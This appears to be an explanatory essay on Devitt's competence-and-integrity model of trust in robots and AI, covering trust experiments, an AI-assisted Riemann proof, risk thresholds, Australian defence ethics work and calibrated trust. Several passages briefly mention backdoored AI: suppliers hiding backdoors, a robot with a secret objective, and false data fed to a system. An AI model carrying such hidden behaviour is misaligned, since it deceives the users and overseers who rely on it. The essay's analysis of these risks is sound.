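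The robot planned better than the participants, and they were happy to let it plan. This counts against the idea that people turn away from superhuman systems, but it is weak evidence about trust. Participants' questionnaire answers about whether the robot was trustworthy did not differ significantly between the three arrangements, and they may have given up control simply to avoid work. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) similarly found in interviews that students trusted AI less than human experts but relied on it more, because it was easy to reach and they could ask it questions anonymously.

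In a second experiment, a person took the robot's place and pretended to plan with pen and paper, while the researchers secretly used the same scheduling program. Participants reported more mutual trust with this person than others had with the robot. The planning was equally skilled in both cases, so planning skill cannot explain the difference. Devitt writes that people preferred to hand decisions to robots even when they viewed their human co-leader more favourably, but nobody in the study worked with both.

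Gombolay and colleagues also changed only the robot's authority, so their results cannot show how people's responses change with the robot's skill. A Lego schedule is easy to understand, whereas Devitt worries about decisions that people can't follow. The participants were students and young professionals who spent 90 minutes in the laboratory, and factory workers who might lose their jobs to robots could react differently.

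More recent studies test related ideas. Mao and colleagues varied whether their assistant displayed one function or three. Displaying three made it seem more versatile but had no reliable effect on trust. People who thought the assistant was more intelligent had more trust in its ability, benevolence and integrity, but the study did not compare its skill with a human's.

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested how explanations affected 752 people. Participants who saw an AI's reasoning trusted the AI more and agreed with it more often. This fits Devitt's view that people trust what they can understand. But they made less use of relevant information that they had and the AI lacked, so the explanations made them trust the AI too much.

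None of these experiments varied an AI's skill from below the human level to above it. A direct test would do that while keeping the system's honesty and explanations the same, and would measure trust separately from use. It would also need both tasks where people could understand the superhuman answers and tasks where they couldn't, to show whether skill or opacity reduces trust.

### A proof that nobody had understood

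In November 2026, mathematicians faced something close to Devitt's case. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. Kit Yates, in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), suggested that this might be mathematics' own move 37.

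One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), declared "full confidence" in the proof. They had confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement of the hypothesis was the right one, which experts had already vetted.
2. The code compiled without errors.
3. It proved exactly that statement, according to two independent tools.
4. Several separately written checkers accepted every step.

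Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports another successful check, along with a 265-page guide for human readers. The guide is unfinished and relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

People therefore accepted a superhuman result before they understood it, which is a clear counterexample to the idea that people must understand an AI's work before they will rely on it. It is less clearly a counterexample to the competence hypothesis, because nobody had to trust Claude. The checkers would have accepted the same proof from a known liar, and the communities ran their checks on an inert copy in case the original files contained malicious code.

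Understanding still matters to mathematicians for other reasons. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute will not pay its million-dollar prize for the proof until mathematicians understand it and broadly accept it.

Soldiers could not check a battlefield order in the same way. Mathematicians had an exact statement of what the proof had to establish, but there is none for what makes an order wise or lawful. An order also depends on facts, such as where the enemy is, and if those are wrong, even flawless reasoning can still get people killed. Software could check narrower points, such as whether a route avoids every hospital on a map, but the map would have to be right. Soldiers under fire also usually can't wait a day for the result, as the mathematicians could.

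### Stakes and thresholds

Devitt argues that how much trust a decision requires also depends on what happens if it goes wrong. As an illustration, she suggests that on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 1 (absolute trust), a patient may need to trust a brain surgeon at 0.99, while a shopper needs to trust a checkout clerk at only 0.65. If PARO breaks down, its owner loses little, but if a rescue robot breaks down during an evacuation, people could die.

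The same software may therefore be good enough for one job and not for another. Devitt imagines a robot that picks capsicums and drops one in ten. A farmer might accept this, but nobody would accept a rescue robot that dropped one child in ten from a boat. If it had to lift ten children, the chance of dropping at least one would be about 65%. The real chance could be higher, because children are heavier than capsicums and they move.

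Devitt does not explain how to set a threshold, but decision theory offers a way if her numbers stand for the probability of success. Let G be how much better off someone will be if the system works than if she had not used it, and L how much worse off if it fails. Using it is worthwhile, on average, when the probability of success is greater than

L / (L + G)

The threshold is 0.99 if the loss from failure would be 99 times the gain from success, and about 0.65 if the loss would be a little under twice the gain.

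The formula also implies that high stakes do not always require high trust. If the boat is sinking and no other rescuer can reach it, a child the robot drops is no worse off than one left on board, so L is zero. A robot that saves nine in ten children is then well worth using. The same robot becomes unacceptable if a human crew could save more. Devitt's thresholds therefore depend on the alternatives as well as the stakes.

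Higher thresholds also take much more evidence to meet. At the usual 95% level of statistical confidence, showing that a system works more than 65% of the time takes seven successes in a row, while showing that it works more than 99% of the time takes 299. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble the job. 299 perfect harvests would not show that a robot is reliable at rescues, and no number of successful tests before 2025 would have exposed the grue robot.

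## Use in Australian defence work and in research on human-machine teams

In mid-2019, Devitt helped organise a workshop in Canberra on how Australia's military could develop AI ethically. It drew 104 people from 45 organisations, including the armed forces, universities and defence companies. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020) reports the outcome and uses the two-component model of trust to interpret it. Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group published the report, which does not represent an official Defence position.

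Participants posted claims about military AI on an online platform, voted on them and added evidence for or against. Devitt owned the platform and declared this as a possible conflict of interest. The organisers sorted the results under five "facets" (responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability). They also developed three tools for managing ethical risks: a checklist, a matrix for recording who will deal with each risk, and a detailed plan for contractors on larger, riskier projects.

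### How the report changed the model

The 2018 chapter applied the model to "a person or robot", while the 2020 report applied it to a "human-AI system", which includes the people who work with the machine. This kind of system becomes more skilled when its operators train, more reliable when engineers test it better, and more experienced when it learns from more data.

The account of integrity changes more. In 2018, Devitt was inclined to look for integrity in a system's makers. Devitt and colleagues later state outright that systems have no integrity of their own, and that any integrity in their behaviour comes from the people and organisations around them. This avoids questions about a machine's motives, but an honest team can still accidentally build a system that misleads its users. Under the revised model, this is a failure of competence, and no one could have predicted it from the team's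 honesty.

The report uses Google Maps to show how people can trust a product without trusting its maker. Users trust Google to be good at mapping, even if they suspect it of abusing the power its information gives it. This is hard to fit into the 2018 model, because a single value for trust can't represent someone who believes Google's directions but not its promises about data. It also conflicts with the earlier claim that people carry judgments of integrity from one task to another, since suspicion of Google should then spread to its maps. Devitt and colleagues instead allow an operator to trust different aspects of one system to different degrees.

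Their other example is an enemy drone. Soldiers who know its usual flight path can rely on it to keep to that path when they plan countermeasures, although they don't trust it. Devitt and colleagues call the drone "low integrity technology", but its operators may be honest with their own side and lack only goodwill towards the soldiers. Mayer's model, which separates benevolence from integrity, describes this better.

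The rest of the report's discussion of trust covers seven practical topics, including safety, supply chains and testing, and some of it bears on Devitt's robot with a secret objective. Participants warned that AI from insecure suppliers could contain backdoors, and the report quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but never prove their absence. Devitt and colleagues suggest that buying AI should perhaps be more like buying art, where each item comes with a history of certification. This would give buyers evidence about the makers that product tests can't provide.

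### Trust between machines, and military leadership

In *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*, Devitt and Copeland (2021) extend the model to trust between machines. They attribute this extension to the 2020 report, but that report's description of the model only raises the question of how trust might differ between humans, AI and autonomous systems.

The devices that check wireless beacons in Devitt's chapter can measure a beacon's reliability, but if machines don't have integrity, the devices can't measure it. Before accepting target data from another drone, a drone would also have to check who controls the sender, and its designers would have to build in a way to do that.

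Devitt and Copeland also note that the model is consistent with Australian military leadership doctrine, which emphasises character and professional competence. The parallel works best for the human members of a team, since according to the 2020 report machines have no integrity of their own. Devitt and Copeland place the doctrine's third value, understanding, under responsibility. As part of responsibility, the 2020 report requires commanders to understand a system well enough to anticipate the consequences of using it. In 2018, Devitt had already treated human understanding as critical to trust.

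When Devitt and Copeland wrote, Australia had no AI governance framework specifically for defence, but one company had adopted the 2020 method and Australia was trialling it with allies. They quote the analyst Stanley-Lockman, who called the method "the clearest articulation of ethical AI for defense among the Indo-Pacific allies". Her praise was for the method, especially its tools for checking that contractors have dealt with ethical risks, so it doesn't show that anyone adopted the model of trust.

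### What the case studies used

Two case studies show the same difference between using the method and using the model. In *Case Study*, Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022) applied the method to an imagined command system that would let one person direct many uncrewed vehicles. They based the system on Allied IMPACT, a research system built by Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. One operator used it to manage 17 vehicles in a 2018 exercise.

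Gaetjens and colleagues describe the two-component model in one paragraph and then work through the report's seven topics. They don't assess the system's competence and integrity separately, although some of their findings would fit under those headings. They argue that Australia's trust in jointly built AI depends on its trust in its partners, which is partly a matter of integrity. They also mention that operators of Allied IMPACT sometimes couldn't tell which of several attacks its authorisation tool was referring to, which is a failure of competence.

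They add a point missing from the chapter's definition of trustworthiness. A system may deserve trust without receiving it, because people must first recognise its good qualities through education, training and familiarity. But they also claim that AI must be trustworthy for people to trust it, and Tesla drivers who took their hands off the wheel are a counterexample.

The other case study concerns Athena AI, software that warns soldiers about people and objects they must not attack. It looks for protected symbols and signs that someone is injured or surrendering. Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022), in an article also titled *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, describe how lawyers, philosophers and engineers worked through difficult scenarios and produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework. The developers review it every six months and keep a matrix of ethical risks.

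Roberson and colleagues organise their results by the five facets and do not use competence and integrity. Under trust, they describe how the developers separated the data for training the AI from the data for checking it. Devitt co-wrote both case studies, so neither is an independent test of the method. The Athena project also began in 2018 and supplied some of the ideas behind the method's tools.

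### Calibrated trust

Unlike Devitt's model, research on human-autonomy teaming, in which people and autonomous systems share a task as one team, often focuses on whether a person's trust matches what the system can do. John Lee and Katrina See call such trust "calibrated" in their influential 2004 review, *Trust in Automation*. According to *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), people who trust a technology too much may use it when it isn't safe, and people who trust it too little may not use it at all.

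Suppose software labels vehicles as military or medical (the example and its numbers are invented). It is right 95% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in smoke. An operator should check a label herself unless it is at least 90% likely to be right.

- If she assumes 95% accuracy everywhere, she overtrusts the software in smoke, where 40 of every 100 labels she accepts will be wrong.
- If she saw it fail in smoke and now assumes 60% everywhere, she undertrusts it in clear weather and wastes time checking good labels.
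- If half her work is in smoke and she assumes the average, 77.5%, she is right about its overall record but still checks every label.

She does best by accepting labels in clear weather and checking them in smoke. Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how precisely trust reflects such differences in capability.

Devitt described overtrust and undertrust in 2018 but offered no method of calibrating trust. The Tesla drivers who took their hands off the wheel, against the company's rules, overtrusted their cars. The offshore drilling crews who ignored their automated system, and made less efficient decisions as a result, seem to have undertrusted it. Others stopped supervising the system because they had too much else to do. Devitt attributes this to their level of trust as well, but an overworked operator may stop watching a system she doesn't trust at all, and reducing her workload would help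 more than calibrating her trust.

The 2020 report discusses calibrated trust under "confidence", a governance topic, and doesn't connect it to the two-component model. Workshop participants considered whether an AI giving advice should also state how confident it is. They asked whether an AI that reports 65% confidence can assess its own limits well enough for that number to be useful.

The report distinguishes two kinds of confidence that a user would need. One is how likely the AI's label is to be correct. The other is whether the AI's training covered that kind of object in the first place. Many image classifiers can't express the second kind, because they use a function called softmax that turns raw scores into probabilities adding up to 1. Imagine a classifier that knows only tanks and trucks. Shown an ambulance, it might give "truck" a score of 4 and "tank" a score of 1. Softmax then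 gives

P(truck) = e⁴ / (e⁴ + e¹) ≈ 0.95

The classifier reports 95% confidence that the ambulance is a truck because the formula does not include "neither" as an option. AlexNet's very high confidence in the starfish example shows the same weakness, so the report recommends measuring the second kind of confidence by other means.

Better confidence reports would help people calibrate their trust in a system's competence but would tell them much less about integrity. A supplier who hid a backdoor could also keep the system's confidence figures accurate until someone used the backdoor.

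The report also warns that people tend to learn a new technology by watching it work and so don't discover its limits. This suggests operators should train on cases where the system fails. Athena's developers wanted operators to learn when to trust the AI, when to cross-check it and how to interpret its confidence ratings.

### When a superhuman system loses trust

Devitt's competence hypothesis predicts that people will trust a system less as its skill rises far above their own. If the system really is more reliable, this loss of trust is undertrust by Lee and See's standard.

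People can only calibrate their trust to the evidence they have. Suppose an AI planner succeeds 99% of the time, and a commander has seen it succeed ten times in a row. With 95% confidence, she can conclude only that it succeeds more than 74% of the time. Her caution would be reasonable, even though the planner deserves more trust. After 299 straight successes in similar conditions, the same caution would be a mistake, even if she still didn't know how the planner worked.

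Understanding a system matters more when nobody can score its results, as with a battle plan that may have succeeded by luck. The response the hypothesis describes is therefore sound for some superhuman systems and mistaken for others.

Devitt later gave more weight to a system's record. In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2020), she asks what a weapon must know before it may act. She cites her 2018 chapter for the idea that theories of knowledge can help assess whether people, machines and teams are trustworthy, but she bases her argument on those theories rather than on competence and integrity.

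Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A thermometer, for example, can be reliable without giving reasons for its readings. Devitt argues that people can therefore test and trust an AI system without knowing how it reaches each decision. She also imagines a weapon that works out faster than any human could which corner of a building to strike to reduce harm, and suggests that this advantage is a reason to consider using it. This is hard to reconcile with her earlier view that soldiers ought not to trust a baffling AI commander, even if it has proved better than humans.

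War creates a problem for reliabilism because the enemy tries to make reliable processes fail. In one of Devitt's examples, a soldier in a tank receives a usually reliable surveillance feed, which the enemy has secretly replaced with false data showing civilians in front of her target. By coincidence, there really are civilians there. Her belief is true and she has good reason to hold it, but she is right only by luck, because she would have believed the same thing if the street had been empty. Philosophers call this a Gettier case. Success in ordinary tests gives little protection against such tricks, so testers also need to feed the system false data.

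Devitt then compares three ways to design an autonomous system. The first follows virtue epistemology, which attributes knowledge to an agent whose beliefs are true because of its own skill. The second follows Bayesian epistemology, which treats beliefs as probabilities to revise as evidence arrives. The third combines the two.

| Design | When the system acts | Devitt's example |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue epistemology | Only when it knows | A ship's automatic gun that checks the range, speed and path of an approaching object |
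| Bayesian epistemology | When the evidence makes acting rational, even without knowledge | A supply vehicle that predicts where obstacles will move |
| Both | On probabilities for low-risk actions, and on knowledge, with human input, before using lethal force | A drone that navigates under uncertainty but needs more before it attacks |

The combined design applies the chapter's point about stakes within a single machine. But a system can't determine from its own inputs whether it has knowledge, because a false feed can look exactly like a true one. In practice, "act only when you know" means acting only after stricter checks, and engineers still have to decide how strict those checks should be.

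Devitt expects people to demand that autonomous weapons be many times more competent than human soldiers in the same conditions. If so, trust in these weapons would have to peak well above the human level, contrary to the competence hypothesis. Her reason is that one error could recur in thousands of copies. If each of 1,000 soldiers independently has a 1% chance of misreading an unfamiliar medical symbol, about ten will get it wrong. If 1,000 drones share one program with a 1% chance of the same error, the average is also ten, but either all the drones get it wrong or none do. This is a reason to demand greater skill, but also to look for shared faults before deployment and to avoid giving every drone the same software.

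### The language of trust in defence

Military writing about AI often treats trust as something to increase. The 2020 report includes the question "How can AI be trusted?" and lists operators, commanders, the government and the public as those whose trust defence systems need. *Trusted Partners*, by Konaev, Huang and Chahal, describes an American military vision in which machines become partners to human operators as well as tools. The British defence think tank RUSI says trust at every level is essential to adopting AI for military decisions.

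Such language is open to two objections. First, if trust should match how trustworthy a system is, a document that sets trust as a goal may encourage overtrust. Second, Ryan's worry about responsibility applies especially to weapons. When a weapon kills a civilian, calling it a "trusted partner" can draw attention away from the people who built, approved and deployed it.

RUSI defines trust in AI as holding certain expectations about how the AI will behave, without assuming that it has intentions or morals. This answers part of Ryan's case because it avoids treating the machine as a person. But the definition is too broad on its own, because soldiers also have firm expectations about enemy drones without trusting them.

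In a better reply, *Keep Trusting* defends the term "trustworthy AI" by treating trust in AI and trust between people as distinct ideas with a shared core. On this view, trustworthy AI must be more than reliable, because its design and use also involve ethical values. This explains why the enemy drone is predictable but not trustworthy. But the defence works only if readers distinguish the two kinds of trust, and the word "partner" makes that harder.

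Australians seem able to judge a machine and its users separately. Devitt and Copeland cite a 2020 survey of more than 2,500 people, who had low trust in AI systems but generally accepted or tolerated them. Respondents most trusted research institutions and defence organisations to use AI, and least trusted commercial organisations. Defence documents could make the same distinction by stating who is asking for trust, and for which task.
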